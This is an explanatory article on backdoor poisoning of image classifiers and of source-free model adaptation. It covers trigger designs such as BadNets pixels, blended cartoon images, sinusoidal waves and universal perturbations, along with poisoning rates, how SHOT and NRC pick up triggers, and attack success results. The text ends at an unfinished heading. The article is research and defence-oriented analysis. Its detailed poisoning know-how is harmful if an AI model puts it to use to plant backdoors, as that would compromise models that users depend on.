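# Backdoor triggers in attacks on model adaptation: hand-made images and universal perturbations

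## What is a backdoor trigger, and how can model adaptation be attacked?

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from example pictures, so whoever supplies them has some influence over what it learns. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the classifier. When a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the classifier gives an output the attacker has chosen, and otherwise it behaves normally. In model adaptation, a user takes a finished classifier and tunes it on new, unlabelled pictures. This gives an attacker two places to plant a backdoor, and the choice of trigger matters a good deal in both.

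### One bright pixel

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea in *BadNets* with a one-pixel trigger. They copied a random share of the training images in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In each copy, they brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner and changed the label to a digit of their choice, so a 1 with a bright corner pixel might be labelled 5. Then they trained an ordinary digit classifier on the originals and the altered copies together. They had checked beforehand that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no unaltered image could set off the backdoor by accident.

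In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues report that the attack worked for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. It was least successful at turning 1 into 5, but still succeeded on 99.91% of the images with a lit corner. The error on untouched digits was between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for an honestly trained network, so a user who tests the network on such digits sees nothing wrong.

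One variant of the attack trained networks to read any digit with the trigger as the next digit up. Training on these false labels produced filters (the small pattern detectors in a network's first layer) that recognised only the trigger. The researchers also backdoored networks that classify street signs. These networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker-sized trigger as speed-limit signs. One of them also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

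Gu and colleagues distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial perturbation, a faint change to an input that causes an honestly trained network to err. To make an adversarial perturbation, the attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to work. A backdoor attacker compromises the network itself and can therefore choose the pattern freely, though an attacker who doesn't control the labels has less freedom.

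The class to which the attacker wants the model to assign triggered images is the target class; in the example above it was 5. For the remaining vocabulary, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, provide a convenient reference. The poisoning rate is the number of training images that the attacker has altered, divided by the size of the training set. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class:

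$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t]$$

where $f$ is the model, $T$ adds the trigger to an image $x$, and $t$ is the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, use a stricter version that leaves out test images which belong to the target class already. The choice matters more than it might seem. Given ten classes of equal size, a perfect classifier with no backdoor at all has an ASR of 10% on the looser definition and zero on the stricter one. With 31 or 65 equal classes, as in two common adaptation benchmarks, the gap shrinks to about 3 or 1.5 points.

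### Changing the labels, or leaving them alone

The digit attack is a case of dirty-label poisoning. Under the current definition, given in *Diversity Matters* (2026), the attacker selects images from outside the target class, adds the trigger to them and relabels them as the target class. This is the easy method for the attacker. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) points out that when a network is given two similar images with different labels, it can tell them apart only by the trigger.

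The altered images are plainly mislabelled, however, so a careful person can find them. Turner and colleagues tested a crude check. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy examples, applied it to a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and ranked the images by how badly the given label disagreed with the classifier's prediction. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among the 300 most suspicious, and anyone looking through those 300 could see that the poisoned images had the wrong labels.

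Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the trigger only to images that truly belong to the target class and leaving every label unchanged. *NT-ML* (2025) notes that clean-label attacks are stealthier but have lower success rates. A network can classify a picture of a bird labelled "bird" from the bird itself, so it has little need to learn a pattern in the corner. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images, it mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded an ASR of 50%. The network came to rely on the trigger only after they distorted the images slightly to make the real content harder to learn from.

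Barni and colleagues avoided such distortion but had to alter more images. Their trigger was a faint brightness ramp across MNIST digits. With the digit 4 as the target class, the ASR was 23% when 20% of that class's training images were altered and 69% when 40% were. Other digits were easier targets, but the ASR dropped quickly when less than 20% of the images were altered. They contrast this with the 1–4% that sufficed in earlier work with changed labels. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because their percentages are shares of one class, and 20% of one digit in ten is only about 2% of the whole training set. They do not state whether the 1–4% is a share of one class or of the whole set. Poisoning rates in this literature should therefore be compared with care.

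### Adapting a model without its training data

A classifier that works well on one kind of picture often does badly on another. For example, a model trained to recognise household objects in product photographs may misclassify clip art of them. Here the product photographs are the source domain and the clip art is the target domain. The two domains have the same classes, but their pictures look different. Labelling a new set of pictures would solve the problem, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers developed methods that tune the model on unlabelled pictures from the target domain. Until around 2020, most of these methods also required the labelled source data during tuning.

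Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, removed the need for source data during adaptation. In their setting, the user must produce a better model for the target domain using only a trained source model and unlabelled target images. This is model adaptation, which many papers call source-free domain adaptation. They argued for it mainly on privacy grounds. Source data may include images from personal phones, surveillance footage or hospital records, and its owner may be unwilling or legally unable to share it. A model is also much smaller to send. For VisDA-C, a large benchmark, the source images take up 7,884.8 MB and the source model 172.6 MB.

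Adaptation can improve accuracy considerably. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives baseline results for OfficeHome, a benchmark of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles. Averaged over all pairs of styles, an unadapted source model classifies 59.0% of the target images correctly. Tuning with SHOT, Liang and colleagues' algorithm, raises this to 70.4%, and a rival algorithm, NRC, achieves about the same accuracy.

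Because the source data is private, however, the user cannot inspect the images used to train the source model. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) observe in *AdaptGuard* that adaptation methods trust the model's provider unconditionally, and that many existing backdoor defences are unusable here because they require some of the clean training data. The target images are unlabelled, so an inspector cannot look for wrong labels there either.

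### The malicious supplier of a model, and of data

Someone who provides the source model can plant the backdoor before the user receives it. In the *AdaptGuard* scenario, this supplier owns the labelled source data, adds a trigger to a random portion of the images, relabels those images as the target class and trains the source model on the result. This is ordinary dirty-label poisoning, but the usual risk that someone else will notice the wrong labels is gone because the supplier never shares the images. The supplier also controls the training procedure and can check the model's clean accuracy before delivery.

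The model supplier does not control the adaptation itself. The user chooses the target images and the algorithm, and tuning might remove the backdoor. Some early evidence suggests that a backdoor can partly survive retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs and retrained it on clean images to recognise Swedish ones. The new model was right on 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger, whereas a model that had never been backdoored scored 72.7% and 70.2%. However, this result may not apply to model adaptation, because the user in that experiment had labelled data and retrained only the last layers of the network, while SHOT freezes the final classifier and tunes the layers before it.

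The attacker can also be someone other than the model's creator. The journal version of *BadNets* examined two popular online collections of pretrained models, the Caffe Model Zoo and the Keras library, and found weaknesses in both that would let an outsider swap in a backdoored model during download.

A malicious data supplier has much less control. In the 2024 paper by Sheng and colleagues, this attacker provides only the unlabelled target images, has no access to the source model and does not know which algorithm the user will run. In the most restricted case, the attacker supplies only the images of the target class. The attacker may have the true labels, or can get pseudo-labels (labels assigned by a model instead of a person) from CLIP, an openly available model that matches images with text. The attacker uses these labels to find the images of the target class, adds the trigger to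 them, leaves any others unchanged and releases the whole collection without labels. This amounts to clean-label poisoning when the attacker uses true labels. With CLIP, some images from other classes may be selected by mistake.

The attacker can also train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) assumes an attacker with much the same powers against a different kind of unsupervised learning. This attacker has a small share of the data, no access to the victim's model, and a surrogate that learns from similar images. The paper motivates the threat by noting that people often collect unlabelled images in bulk from weakly curated or untrusted sources.

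*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) argues that poisoning an original training set usually takes an insider, whereas outsiders can get at the new data used later to adapt the model. That seems right, but most of the experiments by Sheng and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the entire unlabelled dataset, even though the target class makes up only about 2.5% of OfficeHome. Their attacks were less successful at lower poisoning rates. The assumption of full control fits a user who buys a ready-made collection from one vendor, but it fits less well when someone gathers images from many places, because any one contributor may own only a few images of the target class.

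### What a trigger has to do

The data supplier's attack places stricter requirements on a trigger, the most basic being that the pretrained network must respond to it. In the digit experiment, training with false labels produced a new detector for the bright pixel. Adaptation adjusts a finished network without labels, and Sheng and colleagues consider this process too weak to implant new features easily. They therefore choose triggers with "semantic information", meaning content that the source model is likely to extract already. One is a cartoon picture blended into the whole image. The other is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single bounded pattern that changes a model's prediction on most images. Their reasoning is plausible, but the paper offers it as a premise of the design. Whether a network picks up a trigger evidently also depends on the images the trigger is added to. Working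 with labelled data, Barni and colleagues found that their brightness ramp worked on digits, which sit on plain dark backgrounds, but was hard for the network to detect in textured photographs of traffic signs, so they switched to a wave pattern.

A trigger must also survive data augmentation, the random crops and flips that training pipelines apply to each image to add variety. The attacker adds the trigger before augmentation. A single pixel in the bottom right corner is very fragile, since a crop can remove it and a flip moves it to the other side. Turner and colleagues addressed this by repeating their small pattern in all four corners.

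The attacker must also get the model to associate the trigger with the target class, without controlling any labels. During adaptation, the only labels are pseudo-labels produced by the model itself. If the trigger is on images that the model already assigns to the target class, the model can learn the association as a by-product of tuning. As in every clean-label attack, this is difficult because the image content is enough to classify the picture, so the model has little need to rely on the trigger. The pseudo-labels are also unreliable. An unadapted model that classifies 59% of OfficeHome correctly will initially assign many of the triggered images to other classes.

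Finally, clean accuracy must stay intact, or the user may discard the model. According to Barni and colleagues, the trigger should be sufficient for the network to predict the target class, but not necessary. If too many of the class's images carry the trigger, the network may ignore the real features of the class and fail on images without it. Sheng and colleagues found that poisoning with the blended picture lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on Office, a smaller benchmark with 31 classes, and by 0.2 points on OfficeHome, even though the data supplier can alter every image of the target class. This is probably because the source model had already learned the class from clean pictures. However, average accuracy can hide a larger loss in a single class. If a class makes up 2.5% of the images, losing a tenth of its accuracy would lower the overall figure by at most a quarter of a point.

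## How does a model learn a trigger from images without labels?

During adaptation, the model can link a trigger to the target class only through its own guesses about the images. In *Can We Trust the Unlabeled Target Data?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) attacked two algorithms, SHOT and NRC, which use these guesses in different ways. They later revised the paper as *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, changing how the attacker chooses which images to poison.

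### SHOT: moving the features to fit a frozen classifier

SHOT, a method by Liang and colleagues, divides the source model into an encoder and a classifier. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the classifier turns the features into a probability for each class. SHOT freezes the classifier and tunes only the encoder, because without the source data, the classifier is the best remaining record of how the source features were arranged. Tuning moves the features of the target images until they fall on the correct side of the fixed class boundaries.

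To decide where the features should go, Liang and colleagues consider what a well-adapted model's outputs would look like. It should be confident about each image, and its predictions over the whole collection should cover all the classes. Two loss terms express this (a loss is a quantity that training tries to make small):

$$L_{\mathrm{ent}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_k(x_i)\log p_k(x_i), \qquad L_{\mathrm{div}} = \sum_{k}\bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

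Here $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ for image $x_i$, and $\bar p_k$ is its average over all $n$ target images. The entropy term $L_{\mathrm{ent}}$ is smallest when the model puts all its probability on one class for each image. A model could minimise this term alone by assigning every image to the same class, which would be useless. The diversity term $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ penalises this, because it is smallest when $\bar p_k$ is the same for every class. On OfficeHome, tuning with the entropy term alone lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 55.5%, while tuning with both terms raised it to 70.5%.

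These terms can still make the model more certain of a mistake. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from the second of five classes, for which the model outputs probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Reducing the entropy may push this image into the first class. SHOT therefore adds pseudo-labels that draw on the whole collection. For each class, it computes a centroid, which is the average of all the target images' features, weighted by the probability of that class:

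$$c_k = \frac{\sum_i p_k(x_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i p_k(x_i)}$$

where $g(x_i)$ is the feature list of image $x_i$. Each image then gets the label of the nearest centroid. SHOT measures nearness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two feature lists and ignores their lengths. It recomputes the centroids from these labels and assigns the labels again. Liang and colleagues found that one such repetition was enough.

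A third loss term then trains the model to give each image's pseudo-label a high probability. SHOT updates the pseudo-labels at the start of every pass through the data, for up to 15 passes. Adding pseudo-labels raised OfficeHome accuracy from 70.5% to 71.8%, so most of SHOT's improvement there comes from the entropy and diversity terms. The entropy term also affects the attack, because it reinforces whichever class the model already rates most likely for a triggered image.

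### NRC: making neighbours agree

In *Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) observe that target images of the same class still form clusters in the source model's features, even when the classifier's class boundaries don't match those clusters. When they applied a model trained on artistic images to real-world photographs, about 75% of an image's nearest neighbours had the correct label. Their algorithm, NRC (Neighborhood Reciprocity Clustering), therefore trains the model to give neighbouring images the same prediction.

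NRC stores the features and the current prediction of every target image, and updates these records batch by batch. For each image, it finds the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity (three of them on OfficeHome) and minimises

$$L_{N} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_{k \in N(i)} A_{ik}\, s_k^{\top} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the model's prediction for image $i$, $s_k$ is the stored prediction for its neighbour $k$, and $A_{ik}$ is a weight. The product $s_k^{\top} p_i$ is largest when both predictions put all their probability on the same class. The weight is 1 if the neighbour relation is mutual, meaning that each image is among the other's nearest, and 0.1 if it is not, because mutual neighbours are more likely to belong to the same class.

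The full algorithm also includes the neighbours of neighbours at the lower weight, uses each image's own current prediction to limit the effect of bad neighbours, and adds a diversity term that serves the same purpose as SHOT's. On OfficeHome, the diversity term and agreement between equally weighted neighbours together raised accuracy from 59.5% to 69.1%. Adding the mutual-neighbour weights raised it to 71.1%, and including the neighbours of neighbours raised it to 72.2%.

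In NRC, the class information comes from the source model's initial predictions and spreads from image to image. The method does not compute class centroids or assign fixed pseudo-labels to images.

### Where the trigger gets in

If every target-class image in the collection carries the same trigger and the encoder responds to it at least slightly, SHOT picks up the trigger when it computes the class centroids. Averaging cancels much of what differs between the images and keeps what they share, so the target-class centroid includes the encoder's response to the trigger. The entropy and pseudo-label terms then train the encoder to produce target-class features for these images. The encoder can base those features on the real object, the trigger or both. Because the classifier is frozen, the backdoor exists only once the encoder has learned to map the trigger to features that the classifier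 assigns to the target class.

In NRC, the trigger affects training through the neighbour search. A shared pattern raises the cosine similarity between triggered images, so more of them become each other's neighbours, and the loss then makes their predictions more similar. If the model already tends to predict the target class for most of them, its predictions for the rest shift towards that class too.

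Sheng and colleagues tracked both algorithms during tuning on one OfficeHome task, using a perturbation trigger. The ASR rose gradually in both, while SHOT's clean accuracy reached a high value early and stayed there. This suggests that the model keeps learning the trigger after it has largely finished learning the new domain, although one task is weak evidence.

Better evidence comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from scratch on unlabelled images. A common method makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar features. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack that pastes a small patch onto images of a single category. A classifier built on the resulting features assigned test images with the patch to that category. The proposed explanation is that the patch looks much the same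 in both copies, so detecting it is an easy way to match them. The network then associates the patch with the category because the patch appears only on images of that category.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, express a similar idea as a formula. They assume that the features of a triggered image $x_*$ are roughly a mixture of the features of the clean image $x$ and the trigger $r$, so that $f(x_*) = (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha f(r)$, where $\alpha$ is the trigger's share. With a plus sign marking the second copy, the similarity that training tries to increase is

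$$f(x_*)^{\top} f(x_*^{+}) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top} f(x^{+}) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\top} f(r^{+}) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^{\top} f(r^{+}) + f(r)^{\top} f(x^{+})\right]$$

The part in square brackets compares the image with the trigger. By increasing the total, training also draws the trigger towards the target-class images in feature space. If the encoder barely responds to the trigger, $\alpha$ is close to zero and this part almost disappears.

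Li and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by adding a barely visible repeating pattern to 1% of the training images. The attack success rate was between 62% and 85%, depending on the learning algorithm. A patch fixed in one corner reached only about 11%, barely above chance. They attribute this low rate to random cropping.

These results apply only partly to adaptation, which starts from a trained model rather than from random weights. SHOT and NRC also have no loss term that compares two copies of the same image, and the 2021 paper suggests that a method without this comparison may not learn the association at all. An adapted model would have to learn it through the pseudo-labels or the neighbours instead.

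### A toy example

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates how strongly the encoder must respond to the trigger. Three numbers describe each image: how much it looks like the target class, how much it looks like one other class, and how strongly the encoder registers the trigger. Every target-class image carries the trigger, so their features and centroid are (1, 0, s), where s is the strength of the trigger feature. Images of the other class are clean, so their features and centroid are (0, 1, 0).

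Adding the trigger to an image of the other class changes its features to (0, 1, s). Its cosine similarities to the two centroids are

$$\cos(\text{target}) = \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}, \qquad \cos(\text{other}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

The image is closer to the target centroid when $s^2 > \sqrt{1+s^2}$, which holds once s exceeds about 1.27, where the trigger feature is somewhat stronger than the object feature. With s = 0.5, the image's similarity is 0.20 to the target centroid and 0.89 to its own class's centroid, so it stays in its own class. With s = 2, the similarities are 0.80 and 0.45, and SHOT would label the image as the target class.

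A trigger that the network barely represents therefore fails, even if the attacker puts it on every target-class image. Success depends on the encoder's response to the pattern, which may have little to do with how visible the pattern is to a person. The malicious data supplier cannot measure s in a model it has no access to, so it must hope that other networks respond similarly. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* describes the same dependence for its own attack, which works only if the poisoned features transfer from the surrogate to the victim.

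In this example, the threshold rises if the attacker controls only some of the target-class images. If half of them carry the trigger, the centroid is (1, 0, s/2) and the threshold is about 1.60. If a tenth carry it, the threshold is about 3.24. This is consistent with the weaker attacks that Sheng and colleagues report at lower poisoning rates.

However, the example is incomplete, because the finished model classifies test images with the frozen classifier, not with centroids. A classifier from a clean source model may give the trigger feature no weight, in which case it still assigns (0, 1, s) to the other class, however large s is. For the attack to work, tuning then has to change the encoder so that the trigger raises the first number as well.

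Suppose the encoder adds b × s to the first number, with b starting at zero, and the frozen classifier uses the first number as its score for the target class. On a triggered image with the target class as its pseudo-label, each step of ordinary gradient descent on the pseudo-label term increases b in proportion to

$$s\,(1-p)$$

where p is the probability that the model already gives the target class. Learning is slow if the trigger feature is weak, and it is also slow if the model is already sure of the answer.

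### Why poisoning without labels is hard

Sheng and colleagues name several obstacles, which this expression helps to explain. The most obvious is that the attacker has no labels to change. When a dirty-label attacker relabels a picture of a dog as a cat, the model gives the false label a very low probability, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the push towards the trigger is about as strong as it can be. An attacker who supplies unlabelled images cannot directly create this mismatch between image and label.

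The victim model has also already converged, meaning that further training on its original task would change it little. According to Sheng and colleagues, such a model tends to ignore patterns irrelevant to its task, and it is hard to add new features to classes it has learned thoroughly. In the toy example, ignoring the pattern corresponds to a small s, and having learned the class thoroughly corresponds to a small 1 − p. An image that the model already assigns to the target class with 99% probability gives one-fiftieth of the push that an image at 50% gives.

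The last obstacle is that unsupervised tuning is weak. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the small part of the parameter space it explores. They report that existing backdoor attacks fail on most adaptation tasks, which fits their account but does not show which obstacle matters most.

Turner and colleagues distorted the target-class images in labelled data. This method relies on the label staying fixed while the image gets worse, but pseudo-labels, which the network assigns itself, change as it learns. Connor and Emanuele (2022) examined this problem in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, using FixMatch, an algorithm that trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. For the unlabelled images, FixMatch uses the network's pseudo-labels instead of labels supplied by the attacker, and only when the network is confident in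 them.

To test the effect of distortion, Connor and Emanuele applied adversarial perturbations of increasing strength to triggered CIFAR-10 images and ran them through a trained classifier. As the perturbations grew, the classifier recognised fewer images correctly, and its predictions spread more evenly over the other classes. Too much distortion would therefore link the trigger to many classes. Standard SHOT has no confidence threshold, so even an uncertain, wrong pseudo-label can link the trigger to the wrong class.

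The attacker thus needs images that are clear enough for the model to assign them to the target class but ambiguous enough for the trigger to be useful. Attackers can achieve this balance in semi-supervised learning, where Connor and Emanuele's attacks reached an average ASR of up to 96.9%. But their victim network was trained from scratch on the poisoned dataset, so the attacks did not have to overcome a model that had already converged.

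### Choosing which images to poison

In adaptation, the attacker's main substitute for labels is the choice of which images to poison. Sheng and colleagues test two ways of choosing them. An attacker with true labels poisons exactly the target-class images. An attacker with pseudo-labels takes the images that another classifier assigns to the target class, then adds 50% more from the remaining images that the classifier gives a high target-class probability. Many of these extra images presumably belong to classes that resemble the target class.

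The 2024 version takes its pseudo-labels from the source model. The attacker cannot inspect the model's parameters but can submit images and see the predictions, for instance through an online service. The 2025 version takes them from CLIP instead, which is more realistic because the attacker needs no access to the victim's model.

Guessed labels could serve an attacker better than true ones, because the source model misclassifies many target-class images. If the attacker puts a trigger on one of those, adaptation initially links the trigger to the wrong class. Choosing images by the source model's predictions largely avoids this, since adaptation starts from that model.

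The toy example shows another reason the extra images can help. Take an image from the other class that also looks much like the target class, with features (0.6, 0.8, 0). It is closer to its own class's centroid, but adding the trigger brings it closer to the target centroid once s exceeds about 0.56, less than half the earlier threshold, if the centroids stay where they were. The model itself then gives the image a false label, and the effect resembles dirty-label poisoning. Sheng and colleagues give a broadly similar explanation, that pseudo-label selection poisons more images and these tend to end up in the target class during adaptation.

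Their 2024 results on Office, whose pictures come from Amazon, a webcam and a DSLR camera, support this for SHOT but not for NRC. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for the blended picture trigger. The NRC averages were calculated from the individual results.

| Source → target | SHOT, true labels | SHOT, pseudo-labels | NRC, true labels | NRC, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
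| Amazon → Webcam | 43.9 | 78.1 | 35.5 | 22.6 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 50.8 | 72.4 | 56.4 | 64.8 |
| DSLR → Webcam | 62.6 | 82.6 | 58.1 | 44.5 |
| Webcam → Amazon | 39.8 | 70.5 | 52.5 | 62.6 |
| Average | 49.3 | 75.9 | 50.6 | 48.6 |

With SHOT, pseudo-label selection raised the ASR by 20 to 34 points on every task. With NRC, the average ASR fell slightly. The ASR rose by 8 to 10 points when the target images came from Amazon but fell by 13 to 14 points when they came from the webcam.

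One possible reason is that NRC uses only close neighbours, whereas SHOT compares each image with a single centroid per class. With NRC, triggered images from a similar class may be nearest to one another and so reinforce their original class. That does not explain why NRC gained on the Amazon domain. Chance may account for some of the difference, because Webcam is a small domain and Sheng and colleagues held out only a fifth of the images for testing.

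Pseudo-label selection also changes both which images carry the trigger and how many do, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A fairer test would poison the same number of images in both conditions. The 2024 experiments always use the first class in the list as the target. As with Barni and colleagues' digits, a different class might have given a different result.

The gain was smaller on OfficeHome. For the blended trigger with NRC, the average ASR rose from 27.4% with true labels to 29.0% with pseudo-labels. For the perturbation trigger with SHOT, the individual results average 20.2% with true labels and 23.4% with pseudo-labels. The 2025 version reports far higher figures for that combination, 75.8% with true labels and 90.7% with CLIP pseudo-labels and extra near-class images. It gives no pseudo-label results for other combinations, so it does not show whether NRC benefits.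 Better selection cannot be the main reason for the increase between versions, because the ASR with true labels rose by more than 55 points.

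## What makes a hand-made trigger learnable?

In the toy example, a trigger worked only if the encoder responded to it strongly. Someone who designs a trigger by hand therefore has to guess which patterns an unseen network will respond to. Sheng and colleagues rely on "semantic information", which they argue a pretrained model is more likely to extract. But "semantic" has several meanings in this literature, and the evidence on hand-made triggers only partly supports their claim.

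### What "semantic" can mean

Abbasi and colleagues use "semantic trigger" for something that could naturally appear in the picture, such as glasses, a clothing colour or a background object. The attacker may not need to edit the image, since a person can put the glasses on. They survey experiments in which real sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts worked as triggers under many conditions but were sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

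A recognisable picture laid over the whole image is semantic in another way. A person can see a faint cartoon over a photograph of a desk lamp, but the cartoon is not part of the scene. Abbasi and colleagues put these overlays in a separate category, blended triggers.

A pattern can also raise the network's score for a class even though a person sees only texture in it. Universal adversarial perturbations work this way.

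Sheng and colleagues apply the term to the overlaid picture and the perturbation, and do not use natural objects. The attacker can partly check that a network responds to the perturbation, because the perturbation changes the surrogate's predictions. Sheng and colleagues only assert that the cartoon meets the requirement, which is not obvious. A model trained on 65 kinds of everyday object has no class for cartoon characters, so it can respond to one only through edges, colours and shapes it learned for other purposes. One could test the claim by measuring how much the overlay changes the source model's features.

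### Blending in Hello Kitty

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the trigger that Sheng and colleagues use, a picture of the cartoon character Hello Kitty. They mix it into each photograph at a fixed weight:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $t$ is the trigger picture (no longer the target class) and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula applies to every pixel, with values from 0 for black to 255 for white. Sheng and colleagues' 2024 experiments used $\alpha = 0.2$, so a photograph pixel of 200 blended with a trigger pixel of 50 becomes 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170.

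Blending changes a pixel by $\alpha(t - x)$. The change is largest where a white part of the picture falls on a black pixel, or the reverse, and even there it is only 0.2 × 255 = 51 levels. It is zero where the picture and the photograph have the same value. The trigger's effect on the pixels therefore varies from one photograph to the next. Blending also removes a fifth of the photograph's contrast, which may make its content slightly harder to recognize.

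Chen and colleagues tested the method on face recognition, using about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the training data. They blended the picture into photographs of randomly chosen faces, labelled them all as one target person, and added them to the training set. This is dirty-label poisoning, which strongly favours learning the trigger. They then trained the DeepID network from scratch and counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target person a probability above 85%.

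They set the blend weight separately for training and testing. A faint trigger is harder to notice in the training set, but the attacker can often use a stronger one at test time. For comparison, they blended in a fixed noise pattern, with each pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 255. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Pattern | Weight in training | Images added | ASR at test weight 0.1 | ASR at test weight 0.2 |
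|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3 | 83.0 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.2 | 75.4 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4 | 38.5 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8 | 53.7 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 1,154 | 94.0 | 99.9 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 1,154 | 94.2 | 99.99 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.9 | 95.6 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.2 | 93.2 |

At equal test weights, Hello Kitty did better than noise in every case, even though the network had seen a much fainter version of it in training. This is the best evidence in the paper that a recognisable picture makes a good trigger. But the two patterns also differ in texture. Noise changes at random from pixel to pixel, so a network that averages over small areas would lose much of it but keep a cartoon's large patches of uniform colour.

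The 115 added images could also make up roughly a fifth of the target person's set, since the dataset has 600,000 frames of 1,283 people, or about 470 per person on average.

The comparison came out differently when Chen and colleagues took VGG-Face, a network pretrained on a large collection of faces, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. Hello Kitty now needed 1,154 images to reach 92.7%, while noise reached 99.86% with 11. The noise had more weight in both training (0.2 against 0.05) and testing (0.5 against 0.2), so these figures are not directly comparable. At a weight of 0.5, noise can change a pixel by more than 120 levels, and the frozen layers probably respond to a change that large whether or not it resembles anything. Chen and colleagues conclude that pretraining can make some triggers harder to plant and others easier.

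That matters for model adaptation, which also starts from a pretrained network. Hello Kitty showed no advantage in this experiment, although one would expect an advantage if pretrained networks strongly favoured recognisable pictures. The experiment is not a close match for adaptation, however, because Chen and colleagues froze the feature layers and retrained the classifier, whereas SHOT does the opposite.

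### The same object, different results

Chen and colleagues also tested semantic triggers, in the sense of natural objects, by pasting purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses onto the faces. They blended the glasses into the training images at a weight of 0.2 and made them fully opaque at test time. With 57 added images, medium or large purple sunglasses gave an ASR above 90%, while large black frames gave only 7.25%. The black frames needed about ten times as many images to do as well.

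Both triggers are glasses, so their meaning can hardly explain the gap. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover a larger area around the eyes. The backdoor never activated when a face wore a different pair from the one in the poisoned images, so the network had apparently learned the look of that pair rather than glasses in general. This may be because some people in the clean images also wore glasses.

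The physical version, in which five people wore real glasses in front of a camera, was less reliable. Digitally edited training images alone did not plant the backdoor, so Chen and colleagues had to add real photographs of other people wearing the same pair. The sunglasses then worked every time for two of the five people with 40 poisoned images, but the ASR for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200. Reading glasses were again the harder trigger to learn.

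### A wave with no picture in it

The wave that Barni and colleagues used on traffic signs, which later papers call SIG, contains nothing a person would recognise. They add it to the image instead of blending it in:

$$x' = x + v, \qquad v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi f j}{m}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the pixel's row, $j$ its column and $m$ the number of columns. The strength $\Delta$ is the largest change to any pixel, and the frequency $f$ is how many times the wave repeats across the image. With $\Delta = 20$ and $f = 6$ on signs 32 pixels wide, the wave adds slightly brighter and darker vertical bands that repeat about every five pixels. Unlike a blend, the wave makes the same change to every photograph, except where a pixel is already close to black or white.

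Barni and colleagues chose the shape to suit the images, as they did with their brightness ramp for digits. They wanted a signal that the network could detect with the same or similar features to those it uses to classify ordinary images. This is close to what Sheng and colleagues ask for, but it doesn't involve meaning.

The wave was only partly successful on 16 kinds of traffic sign. Barni and colleagues altered 20% of the target class's training images and tried four targets, averaging over the seven classes easiest to attack in each case. At the weakest test strength, the ASR ranged from 26% for a danger sign to 73% for a speed limit. At the strongest, it ranged from 78% to 93%. They conclude that the network had learned the wave, but that in many cases only a rather strong version could override the sign's real content. Altering more training images did not help much.

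In another test, they planted two waves at once, one with six cycles for one target class and one with three cycles for another. At a test strength of 40, these had success rates of 80% and 56% on the seven easiest classes. So the network could tell apart two patterns that differ only in spacing and mean nothing to a person.

### Does the meaning of the picture matter?

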